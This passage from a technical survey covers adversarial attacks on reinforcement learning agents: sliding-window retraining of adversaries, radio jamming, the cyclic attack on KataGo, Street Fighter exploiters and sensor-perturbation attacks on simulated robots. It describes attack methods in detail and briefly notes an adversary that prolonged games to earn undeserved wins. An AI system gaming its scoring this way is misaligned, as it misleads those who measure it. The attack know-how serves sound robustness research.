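The part due to stale data grows with the window, and the part due to noise shrinks. Their sum is smallest when W³ = 0.21/(8 × 10⁻⁸), or about 138 steps. With a window of five steps, the estimate is nearly free of stale data but has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. With all 1,000 steps, the standard deviation is under 2 points but the estimate is 20 points too high.

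The faster the agent drifts, the shorter the window should be. The best length is proportional to the drift rate to the power of −2/3, so if the agent drifted eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long, or about 34 steps.

In the coin game, many window lengths work because the adversary only needs to know which side is more likely. At step 1,000, an adversary using any window between 50 and 800 steps wins more than 69% of the time. An adversary that has to learn how a robot responds to pushes in thousands of different positions needs far more data, and may have no window that is both long enough and recent enough. It can collect more transitions between the agent's updates, or the developers can slow the agent's learning. If neither is possible, the developers have to freeze the agent to test it properly.

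The calculation also assumes that the agent drifts steadily. If the agent behaves the same way for a long time and then changes abruptly, a long window is best before the change and a short one just after it. An adversary could try several window lengths in parallel and use whichever best predicted the agent's latest actions, although this takes extra computation.

### A published attack with a sliding window

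Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, built an attack that retrains in this way. It targets contextual bandits, programs that repeatedly choose among options described by numerical features, as a recommendation system might. Unlike a robot's actions, each choice affects only the immediate reward. The programs keep learning during the attack.

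The attacker can slightly alter the features before the program receives them. It can observe the true features and the program's choices, but not the rewards or the program's internal parameters. Because it has no rewards to negate, it first trains a model to imitate the program's choices, then searches for alterations that make the model choose badly. The attack's quality depends on how well the model matches the program's current behaviour.

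In runs of 5,000 rounds, the attacker refits its model every 100 rounds on the latest 400 observations. These observations are about 200 rounds old on average just after a refit and about 300 rounds old just before the next one. Refits already take about a third of the attack's computing time, and refitting after every round would require 100 times as many while reducing the average age by at most 100 rounds.

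The attacker interfered in only 4% of rounds. On data from the review site Yelp, 78.8% of its attempts succeeded against a standard program called NeuralUCB. The success rate was 66.0% against NeuralTS, which adds randomness to its choices, and 53.4% against R-NeuralUCB, which is designed to resist corrupted data. On average, the attack caused 2.8 times as much loss as competing attacks. Those attacks differ from it in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the sliding window.

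Telikani and Gandomi also prove a lower bound on the loss that their attack causes. The guaranteed loss shrinks when refits are rare or when the window is short, because a short window gives the model too few observations. However, the bound has no penalty for a long window. Taken literally, it would favour learning from the whole history, which in the coin game cut the adversary's win rate from 70% to 50%. An attacker would therefore need another way to set an upper limit on the window's length.

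### How quickly an adversary goes out of date

An adversary needs retraining when the agent's policy has changed, regardless of how many steps the change took. Bui and colleagues prove a bound that links the adversary's return to the size of the policy change.

Let ε be the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence in any state between the agent's new policy and its old one, measured in bits, and let R be the adversary's largest possible reward for one step in absolute value. Then the best return that any adversary can achieve against the agent changes by at most

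[ γ √(2 ln 2) · R / (1 − γ)² ] · √ε

This limits the change in what a best response could earn. It doesn't directly limit what an outdated adversary loses by failing to retrain. For that, let U(ν, π) be the return of adversary ν against agent π, and let ν₀ be a best response to the old agent π₀. Against the new agent π₁, the old adversary falls short of the best possible return by

max over ν of U(ν, π₁) − U(ν₀, π₁) = [ max over ν of U(ν, π₁) − max over ν of U(ν, π₀) ] + [ U(ν₀, π₀) − U(ν₀, π₁) ]

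The bound covers the change in the best achievable return, the first bracket. The remaining part is the drop in the old adversary's own return. Bui and colleagues prove a similar bound on how much a fixed agent's return can change when its opponent's policy changes. Swapping the two players gives a bound on this drop.

In the coin game, the best achievable win rate is 70% at both the start and the end, so the first bracket is zero. The frozen adversary's entire shortfall of 40 percentage points comes from the drop in its own performance. A developer who knew only that the best achievable win rate had stayed the same could wrongly conclude that the adversary didn't need retraining.

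For a single round, the same reasoning limits the drop to R√(2 ln 2 · ε). If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the frozen adversary's average score falls from +0.4 to −0.4, a drop of 0.8. The divergence between a 70% and a 30% chance of heads is about 0.49 bits, which gives a limit of 0.82, just above the actual drop.

This bound is much weaker over long episodes, as is the bound on the smoothness loss. With γ = 0.99 and an agent choosing between two actions, it is informative only if the agent's action probabilities have shifted by about one percentage point or less.

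The bound is more useful as a guide to when to retrain. For small changes, √ε is roughly proportional to the shift in the agent's action probabilities, so halving the shift between two retrainings roughly halves the limit on the damage from stale data. Developers have both versions of the agent, so they can calculate the divergence on a sample of states. They could then retrain the adversary whenever the divergence passes a chosen level, which would happen often early on, when the agent changes quickly, and less often later. A sample can miss the state with the largest change, so occasional retraining on a fixed schedule would still make sense.

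### Where each round of training starts

An adversary can retrain from its latest policy or from random weights. Continuing from the latest policy takes less compute if the agent has changed only a little, because most of what the adversary learned still applies. But any flaws in the old policy also carry over, and the adversary may be stuck on an attack that no longer works. Starting from random weights avoids this, but the window of recent transitions may not hold enough data to learn a good attack.

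*Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example of retraining in cycles. A radio agent picks one of 16 channels in each time slot. Two channels are good at any time, and the good pair moves through the channels in a regular pattern. A jammer, also a learning agent, can block one channel per slot. Both agents choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice.

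The radio agent keeps learning and tries a random channel in 10% of slots. Without a jammer, it finds a good channel more than 85% of the time. Wang and colleagues attacked it with a cycle they call stop-retrain-attack:

1. The jammer blocks channels and continues to learn while the agent's accuracy is above 30%.
2. When the accuracy falls below 30%, the jammer stops learning but continues to block channels.
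3. When the accuracy recovers to more than 30%, or the cycle has lasted 2,000 slots, the jammer stops blocking.
4. The jammer reloads the policy it had before its first attack, retrains for 200 slots by listening to the agent, and starts again.

The agent's accuracy fell to 14% on average. Picking one of the 16 channels at random, with no jammer present, would succeed 12.5% of the time, so the attack removed almost all the benefit of the agent's training. Accuracy was still only 34.6% when the jammer could attack in just 30% of slots.

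Each cycle needs so little retraining because the reloaded policy is already good. In the experiments that also included defences, the jammer trained for 200,000 slots before its first attack, a thousand times as long as it retrains in each cycle.

A jammer has reason to stop learning while its attack is working. Under attack, the radio agent tries one channel after another and often picks bad ones. The jammer earns a reward for choosing the same channel as the agent, even a bad one, so it would learn to follow the agent's mistakes and leave the good channels open for the agent to rediscover. The agent's behaviour also changes too quickly to be worth imitating.

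Pausing the jamming also keeps the agent close to a policy for which the old data are still useful, so the jammer doesn't have to track every change in the agent's behavior. If the jamming never stopped, the agent would eventually learn a new policy that avoids it. During a pause, the agent soon returns to its old policy, which the jammer has already learned to beat. This works only if the agent keeps learning while in use and returns to its old policy when the jamming stops.

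### Defences that disrupt retraining

Wang and colleagues also tested three defences that make the agent harder to learn from. In one, the agent chose channels at random, with probabilities that depended on its recent accuracy. This raised its accuracy from 14% to 39%. In another, the agent had two policies with very different sequences of channels and switched between them when its accuracy was low, and its accuracy rose to about 50%.

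The most successful defence, which reached about 90%, had the agent train its own imitation of the jammer. The imitation picked the same channel as the real jammer 82% of the time. When it predicted an attack on the agent's preferred channel, the agent usually chose another one at random.

The 90% figure calls for some caution. Each slot has two good channels, and the jammer can block one of them. If a jammer knew which channels were good and how likely the agent was to choose each, it could always block the good channel the agent favoured, and no agent could get through more than half the time. The real jammer observes only one channel at a time, so its best response may do less damage. But the channels follow a regular pattern, which the radio agent learned from equally limited observations, so a jammer may be able to learn it too. The defence probably works largely by confusing this particular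 jammer, and one trained from the start against the defended agent might do considerably better.

When an adversary fails to retrain against an agent, the agent may look robust only because it is changing in ways the adversary's learning procedure can't follow. Freezing the agent, including any rule it uses to switch policies or randomise its choices, and then training the adversary for much longer would help show whether the agent is robust.

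Retraining can also become unstable when each player reacts to the other. Suppose the coin-picking agent moves away from whichever side the adversary has been guessing. The adversary's guess lags the agent's behavior by about half a window, so the agent may already be moving back when the guess changes. The agent's chance of heads could then swing above and below 50%. The adversary's average win rate could stay near 50%, even though an opponent with current information would usually have a better chance of winning. Training an adversary against a few frozen checkpoints would reveal the swings that the flat win-rate curve hides.

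### Learning from older data with a correction

Discarding old transitions is wasteful if they took a long time to collect. An adversary can sometimes keep them and weight each one to reflect how likely the agent would be to take the same action now.

Suppose the coin-picking agent had a 70% chance of picking heads when the adversary recorded its data and has a 30% chance now. Each recorded heads gets a weight of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, and each recorded tails gets 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. The weighted share of heads is then 30% on average, which matches the agent's current behavior. But the correction makes the data noisier, because a few transitions have large weights. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 100 old picks are equivalent to about 57 new ones. Over a sequence of ten such picks, the weights multiply, so an old sequence counts as only about 0.3% of a new one.

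An adversary that knew these probabilities wouldn't need any data to win at the coin game. The correction is useful when the adversary knows the agent's action probabilities but still has to learn what the actions lead to. The correction requires access to the agent's policy, or a good model of it, and can't provide information about states the old agent never visited.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction in an attack that learns throughout the agent's training. The attack changes the sensor readings of Half-Cheetah, the simulated two-legged runner. A separate network predicts how much return the agent will still earn after an attack of a given strength, and these predictions are used during training to set the attack's strength in each state.

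The attack should make training difficult but not hopeless, so it leaves the agent a share α of the return at stake. Suppose that from some state the agent can expect 1,000 points without an attack and 200 points under the strongest one. With α = 0.6, the attack should leave it at least 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 1,000 = 680 points. The attack is weak when even a small error would make the robot fall, and stronger when the robot can easily recover. Its strength is partly random, so that the network also gets data about attacks it would rarely choose.

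As the agent learns, it reaches states that were rare in the network's training data, and the network's predictions become unreliable. Schott and colleagues warn that the chosen attacks may then shrink to nothing or jump to full strength. Either could make the agent forget the robustness it had gained, or even how to do its task. So they keep updating the network during all 30 million steps of adversarial training, using a store of the latest 100,000 transitions, about 0.3% of the full run.

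Even that store contains actions from earlier versions of the agent. Each saved transition includes the probability the agent gave to its action at the time. During an update, the weight is the probability that a slowly changing copy of the agent would now take that action, divided by the saved probability. Each update looks only one step ahead, so it needs only one such weight and avoids the problem with long sequences. Schott and colleagues also recalculate the strength of the next attack with the current network, because the recorded strength came from an older one.

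In tests with three random seeds, agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well over a wide range of attack strengths, and α = 0.6 worked best. Agents trained against a single attack strength did well mainly at that strength. Training with randomly chosen strengths protected agents over a broader range, but less well than α = 0.6. With some other types of attack, agents trained for one strength were slightly better at that strength.

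These comparisons show the benefit of adjusting attack strength to suit the situation, but they don't isolate the benefit of continual updating. That would require a comparison with a version whose attack network stops learning partway through. The tests also used fixed attack strengths. As with RACER's weakened adversary, the agent's training score against this attack would overstate how well it does against a full-strength one.

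### Attacks that drop out of the window

A sliding window also discards data about the agent's earlier weaknesses. Suppose that after step 1,000 the coin-picking agent suddenly goes back to picking heads 70% of the time. The adversary trained on the last 100 picks is still guessing tails, so its win rate drops to 30%. It switches back to heads after about 50 more steps, when heads become the majority in its window. The adversary that stopped learning at the very beginning, which still guesses heads, immediately wins 70% of the time.

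The delay in the coin example is only fifty steps because a coin has just two sides. An adversary that needed millions of steps to learn to trip a robot might need almost as many to relearn this after its network has learned something else. During that time, its results would make the robot look safe from an attack that an earlier version of the adversary could have carried out immediately.

The radio agent with two policies took advantage of this by switching between them. The jammer had to adapt again after each switch, and Wang and colleagues found that it couldn't quickly regain its full strength. If the jammer had saved a separate policy for each of the agent's two policies, it would have had much less to relearn.

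Developers can do the same by saving a copy of the adversary at regular intervals and testing each new version of the agent against the saved copies as well as the latest one. The copy that does the most damage gives the best lower bound on vulnerability, if its result holds on new episodes. The saved copies need no further training, so running them takes little compute. They can reveal when an old weakness has returned, while the adversary still in training searches for new ones.

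## Game-playing agents that beat old adversaries and lose to new ones

An agent that beats every saved adversary can still lose to a new one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using the simulated robot contests that Bui and colleagues later used. The agents they attacked, called victims in this literature, had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, playing against randomly chosen older versions of their opponent. They froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The adversary could see how the victim acted but not the inside of its network. Training each adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

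In You Shall Not Pass, an ordinary blocker won 47% of games against the victim, which played the runner. The adversary won 86%. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the runner's observation of the blocker's position at a typical starting value. The runner then won 99% of games against the adversary, although it did worse than before against the ordinary blocker. So the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner observed. An odd pose alone wasn't enough, because opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

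The attack didn't work everywhere. In Sumo Humans, the adversaries did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three victims, and in Sumo Ants they did poorly.

As a defence, Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against the adversary that had beaten it, which cut that adversary's win rate to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary forgot how to play the ordinary blocker, while one trained against both kept most of its skill. The researchers then froze the retrained runners and trained new adversaries against them. Retraining may have removed the weakness to confusing poses, but the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, by lying flat and tripping the runner.

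### KataGo and the cyclic attack

These robots were not especially good at their games, so they may have failed because they lacked skill in general. That explanation is much less plausible for KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human.

KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning from a position. Before each move, KataGo searches a tree of possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

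Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves. During training and play it could run KataGo's network on any position, but it could not read the weights. The procedure went like this:

1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays against a frozen, early version of KataGo.
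2. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. The adversary learns only from its own moves, since copying KataGo's moves would teach it to play like KataGo.
4. Once it wins often enough, it faces a later version of KataGo, and eventually one with more search.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the attack on the patched program and got a different adversary, which used a strategy they call the cyclic attack.

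This adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo could usually prevent this by capturing the small group first, but its network underestimates the danger. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

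The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo using 4,096 visits per move. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it can't be beating KataGo by playing better Go. A Go expert among the researchers studied its games, then used its strategy without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

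### Training on positions from the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

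Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest. In their introduction, they report that further training raised the old adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the compute spent on the defence. They don't give the number of visits there, and their detailed results show how much it matters:

| KataGo version | Cyclic adversary | Adversary's wins, 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins, 65,536 visits |
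|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original | 97% | not listed |
| May 2023 | Original with further training | 47% | not listed |
| December 2023 | May 2023 adversary with further training | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | May 2023 adversary with separate further training | 75% | 56% |

Before May 2024, the developers had trained KataGo on positions from the adversary in the third row. That adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits then fell from 65% to 3%. A developer who tested the May 2024 version only against that adversary would have concluded that the defence had almost worked.

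The newest adversary also beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained to beat that version. Its further training had taken only about a quarter of the compute. The older adversary had therefore given a poorer lower bound on vulnerability, so the rising win rates since 2023 don't show that KataGo was becoming weaker. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the older adversary had settled on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

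To find out whether KataGo had weaknesses unrelated to rings, they also trained an adversary from an early checkpoint of the original one, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack. The new adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

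During training, the same adversary had learned to prolong games until they reached a move limit. A position can look won when play is cut short but be lost if the game continues, so the adversary might have been credited with wins it didn't deserve. Tseng and colleagues began counting these games as losses and later increased the penalty. The share of games reaching the limit fell from 59% to zero.

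### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Even if each defence leaves room for another attack, repeating the cycle often enough might use up the attacks. Tseng and colleagues tried nine rounds, starting from the June 2022 version of KataGo (v₀) and the original cyclic adversary (a₀). In round n, they trained a victim vₙ, which played 18% of its training games against the frozen adversary aₙ₋₁ and the rest against itself. They then froze vₙ and trained a new adversary aₙ to beat it. Each new victim and adversary started from its predecessor.

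After training, the researchers played every adversary against every victim and arranged the win rates in a matrix. Each cell in the table below names the usual winner for the first few rounds when the victim has 16 visits.

| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Victim | Adversary | Adversary | Adversary |
| v₂ | Victim | Victim | Adversary | Adversary |
| v₃ | Victim | Victim | Victim | Adversary |

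During the defence phase, a developer sees how v₁ does against a₀, v₂ against a₁, and v₃ against a₂. Each victim ends up beating its adversary, usually in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. Later victims also keep beating the adversaries that earlier victims learned to beat, which looks like steady progress. The weakness appears only when vₙ plays aₙ, the adversary trained against that exact victim.

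Victims remembered how to beat old adversaries partly because of the data they trained on. KataGo samples its training data from a sliding window of recent positions, or rows. If it has produced N rows in total, the window holds

m = m₀ + (0.4/0.65) · m₀^0.35 · (N^0.65 − m₀^0.65)

rows, where m₀ is 250,000. The June 2022 version had trained on 2.9 billion rows, which gives a window of about 68 million. The victims inherited this window, and it was large enough to hold every game from all the earlier defence rounds. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned this, but they think it helped the victims resist old attacks.

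The adversaries had smaller windows and trained for 14 times as many steps in total. In every round, all the data from the previous round dropped out of the window. The new adversaries could still usually beat older victims, so their strategies must have carried over without recent practice against those victims.

A long window can preserve a defence against old attacks, but it contains no examples of attacks that nobody has found. All nine adversaries used rings, though the ring's size, its location and the shape of the group inside it changed between rounds. These differences are minor to a human player, and the same defence works against all of them, but the victims had to learn each variation almost as if it were a new problem.

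### Adversaries that stalled

The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against their own victims once those victims had 16 or more visits. Taken alone, these results might suggest that those three victims were robust.

But the final adversary, a₉, successfully attacked every victim from all nine rounds, even at 4,096 visits. Attacks on all of them therefore existed, though some may have been harder to find. The stalled adversaries had probably become stuck improving the first attack that worked a little. The sixth and eighth had also trained for only about 300 GPU-days each (days of computing on a single Nvidia V100 processor), compared with 1,005 for the ninth.

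The order of opponents also affected training. The fourth adversary first practised against an unfinished version of its victim. When it moved to the finished victim at 64 visits, it won only about 5% of games and made little progress. Training went better after Tseng and colleagues restarted it against the finished victim at four visits and increased the search gradually. They estimate that starting this way would have saved 420 of the round's 1,195 GPU-days.

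### The final victim

The adversary a₉ won 59% of games against v₉, the last victim, when v₉ used 4,096 visits, and 42% when v₉ used 65,536. It had never trained against a victim that used more than 512 visits.

A real-world attacker might have only the finished program, without its earlier versions to practise on. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries that never saw v₁ to v₈. One again started from the early checkpoint and won 81% of games against v₉ at 512 visits. The other started from the finished cyclic adversary and won 91%. Both found new versions of the ring attack. But at 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5% of games.

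The first of these adversaries used 1,401 GPU-days of compute, less than 5% of the roughly 28,300 spent on v₉. But 21,700 of those GPU-days went on KataGo's original training. The other 6,600 went on the original cyclic adversary, the nine defence phases and the eight adversaries that the later victims trained against. The new adversary used about 21% of this smaller total, which is still little compute for an attacker, but the gap is narrower than the 5% figure suggests.

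The defence also seems to have weakened the agent somewhat in ordinary play. The undefended June 2022 version won 66% of games against v₉ when both had 4,096 visits.

### A different kind of network

Every Go program known to be vulnerable to the cyclic attack probably used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that the rule might fail when the stones form a large ring.

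To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary, which had never seen this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Its training used more than four times as much compute as the transformer's, including the original adversary's training, though the further training alone used less. The result is strong evidence that convolutional networks aren't the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that always plays an equally strong opponent with the same blind spots may rarely reach positions that expose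 them. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. They also cite a 2024 network called ResTNet, which combines the two designs and resisted a set of cyclic positions better than a similar convolutional network, but was still vulnerable.

### What the defences gained

The Go defences made some attacks require more compute and succeed less reliably. Before any defence, the cyclic adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and it still won most games when KataGo searched thousands of times more. The two adversaries with access only to v₉ hardly ever won at 4,096 visits. Even a₉, which had trained against all the earlier victims, won less than half its games at 65,536 visits.

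The gain is much harder to see at low search. After about 500 GPU-days of training, the adversary that started from the early checkpoint won more than 60% of games against v₉ at 256 visits. The original adversary took longer than that to learn to exploit undefended KataGo.

The new adversaries' failure at high search also does not prove that v₉ is safe there. Their training curves had flattened, but the original cyclic adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search. Tseng and colleagues could not predict whether more training would have produced a similar jump.

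Defending against known attacks took 282 GPU-days across the nine defence phases, while training the nine adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as many. Tseng and colleagues argue that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. Researchers would need faster ways to find attacks to build that collection, and the attacks would have to differ from each other more than the nine variations on a ring did.

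These findings cover KataGo versions up to May 2024. That month, the developers began releasing larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not test.

### Dedicated exploiters in a fighting game

Self-play might leave fewer weaknesses if an agent trained against a varied population of opponents, including some whose only purpose is to exploit it. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, compared methods of this kind in the video game Street Fighter II. (The results also appear in a Princeton thesis, Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*.)

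They trained agents with five methods and ranked the best ones by Elo rating, the system used in chess. If player A's rating is E_A and player B's is E_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

Li and colleagues then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new opponent, called an exploiter, to beat it. They repeated this with three random seeds and separately tested the agents that play on the left and right sides of the screen.

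| Training method | Highest rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents learning independently | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two agents learning at different speeds | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play (opponents drawn from past versions) | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles (a growing population of best responses) | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
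| League training (a population that includes exploiters) | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The league agent on the left is rated 763 points above the right-hand agent in the second row, so the formula gives it a 99% chance of winning a match between them. But exploiters beat the league agent 94% of the time and the lower-rated agent 90%. Results vary by about five percentage points between seeds, so those two win rates are hard to tell apart. Although the ratings are informative about matches between the agents, they are of very little use for predicting how the agents do against an opponent trained to beat them.

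League training already includes exploiters. At one stage of training, the main agent on the left was beating every right-hand opponent in the league, including the exploiters, except the main agent on the right. Yet even the best league agents lost almost every game to a new exploiter.

Training against other learning agents helped somewhat. An agent that had trained only against the game's built-in opponent lost 99% of games to exploiters on both sides, slightly more than almost all the others. But these agents were far from KataGo's level. The built-in opponent was rated above most of them, so some of their weakness may reflect poor play in general. Human players also found simple ways to beat them fairly consistently, such as staying in a defensive position and using well-timed low kicks.

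## How strong the evaluating adversary has to be

An exploiter may lose to an agent because the exploiter was poorly trained, so evaluators need evidence about the attack's strength to interpret the loss.

Much of this evidence comes from simulated robots whose sensor readings an attacker can falsify. At every step, the attacker replaces the true state s with a false reading ŝ, with each sensor value off by at most ε. The strongest attacks observe the frozen agent to learn how a false reading affects the rest of the episode.

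### Learning which false readings do harm

Robust SARSA is the attack that cut an ordinary walker's return from 4,620 to 914 in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' 2020 experiments. It starts from a record of the agent's normal behaviour and trains a network Q(s, a) to estimate the return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. Each training example consists of a state, action, reward, next state and next action (s, a, r, s′, a′), which is where the name SARSA comes from. Training reduces

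[ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ · max over a″ near a of [ Q(s, a″) − Q(s, a) ]²

The first term keeps the estimates consistent from one step to the next. The second, weighted by λ, penalises estimates that change sharply when the action changes slightly, since such jumps are often network errors that would misdirect the attack. At each step, the attack uses a gradient search to look for the allowed reading ŝ that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)).

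Robust SARSA learns from episodes without an attack, so its estimates are unreliable for actions the agent rarely takes. It also assumes the agent will behave normally after each false reading, although the attacker will falsify the next one too. It can therefore miss a harmful sequence in which no single step looks bad. The gradient search requires access to the agent's weights.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the whole attack as a reinforcement learning problem. Its adversary, SA-RL, receives the true state and outputs a change to each sensor value. The program clips these changes to the allowed range, the agent acts on the altered reading, and the adversary earns the negative of the agent's reward. The frozen agent is part of the adversary's environment, so an optimal policy in that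 environment is the worst possible adversary for the agent. The adversary can learn without access to the agent's weights or gradients.

On Half-Cheetah, an ordinary agent scored 7,117 without an attack, 489 under the Robust SARSA attack and −660 under the SA-RL attack. Robust SARSA nearly stopped the robot, while SA-RL made it run backwards.

The guarantee applies to an optimal adversary, and training may produce a much weaker one. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, SA-RL has to choose 111 numbers at every step and learn from later rewards which of them mattered. The guarantee also assumes that the agent has no memory. If the agent remembers past readings, the adversary needs to keep track of them too, so Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary a network with memory when they attacked such agents.

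PA-AD divides the work. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, describe it as an adversary policy that names the action â it wants the robot to take, followed by a gradient step that looks for a false reading to induce it. Against an agent that takes one definite action for each reading, that step tries to solve

minimise ‖π(ŝ) − â‖² over all ŝ within ε of s

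PA-AD's adversary policy earns the negative of the agent's reward, as in SA-RL, but for Ant it outputs only eight numbers. It can cause only the actions that the gradient step induces. A single step treats the agent's network as linear around s, so it may miss a reading that would have caused the intended action. PA-AD also needs the agent's weights.

PA-AD's smaller output does not always make it stronger than SA-RL. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of adversary with two learning algorithms. PPO learns from data collected with the adversary's current policy, while SAC also reuses older transitions. They attacked ten Ant agents. PA-AD did more damage than SA-RL to seven of them when both adversaries were trained with SAC, but to only four when both were trained with PPO.

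### No single attack is strongest against every agent

Zhang and colleagues tested seven types of agent on each of four robots. The SA-RL attack did more damage than the Robust SARSA attack in 23 of the 28 cases. Four of the five exceptions were agents that had trained against an SA-RL adversary. Against these agents, the researchers tried only learning rates between 0.3 and 3 times those of the training adversary. The test adversaries may therefore have been too similar to the ones the agents had already learned to resist.

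Andam and colleagues compared six training methods on three robots. Robust SARSA attacks produced the lowest return in ten of the 18 cases, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one, although PA-AD had the most attempts. A walker trained against PA-AD averaged at least 4,701 points against every SA-RL attacker and 3,737 against every PA-AD attacker, but the strongest Robust SARSA attacker brought it down to 1,624. Leaving out Robust SARSA because SA-RL has the better theoretical guarantee would have greatly overestimated this agent's robustness.

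The choice of learning algorithm can matter as much as the choice of attack. Nakanishi and colleagues attacked agents trained with the smoothness loss and got these average returns:

| Robot | No attack | SA-RL trained with PPO | SA-RL trained with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,323 | 4,101 | 293 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,617 | 1,528 | 3,686 |

An evaluator who used only PPO would conclude that the walker was almost immune and the hopper fragile, while one who used only SAC would conclude the opposite. Each result is an average over 20 episodes, but the differences are too large for sampling noise to explain.

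A simple attack can also beat several learned ones. An agent trained with SAC has a network that estimates the long-run value of actions, and an attacker with the agent's weights can search for readings that lead to low-value actions. This attack lowered the score of one of Nakanishi and colleagues' Half-Cheetah agents to 4,647, while the best learned adversary lowered it only to 5,216. Simple attacks need very little compute, so evaluators have little reason to leave them out.

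### Testing against 2,328 attackers

Learned adversaries have their own settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of random exploration. Andam and colleagues tried 144 combinations of settings for Robust SARSA, 200 for SA-RL and 432 for PA-AD. They ran each combination with three random seeds, so every agent faced 2,328 attackers. They put the typical number in earlier work at 30 to 200.

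Suppose that only a small share of attackers can break a particular agent, and that evaluators pick attackers at random. The chance that they miss every successful one is:

| Share of attackers that break the agent | 30 attackers | 200 attackers | 2,328 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 74% | 13% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 82% | 10% |

These figures assume that the attackers succeed or fail independently. Attackers with neighbouring settings tend to get similar results, so 2,328 attackers from a grid amount to fewer than 2,328 independent attempts.

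Evaluators could save a lot of computation if the best settings for attacking one agent also worked well against others. To test this, Andam and colleagues attacked agents from six defences with the same 432 PA-AD settings. For each defence, they kept the most damaging 5% of settings, about 22. They then measured the overlap between these sets using Jaccard similarity, the number of settings in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 22 that share 11 settings have a similarity of 11/33, or 0.33. Two random sets of 22 would share about one setting, giving a similarity of about 0.03.

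The most damaging attack settings differed considerably between defences. Andam and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to tune their attacks separately for each defence, and that a short list of settings from an earlier paper can make a new agent look robust. Some of the mismatch could be due to chance, though the reversals between PPO and SAC are hard to explain that way. If 40 settings do almost equal damage, a second run against the same agent may produce a different top 22. Measuring the overlap between repeated runs against one agent would show how much of the difference comes from the defence.

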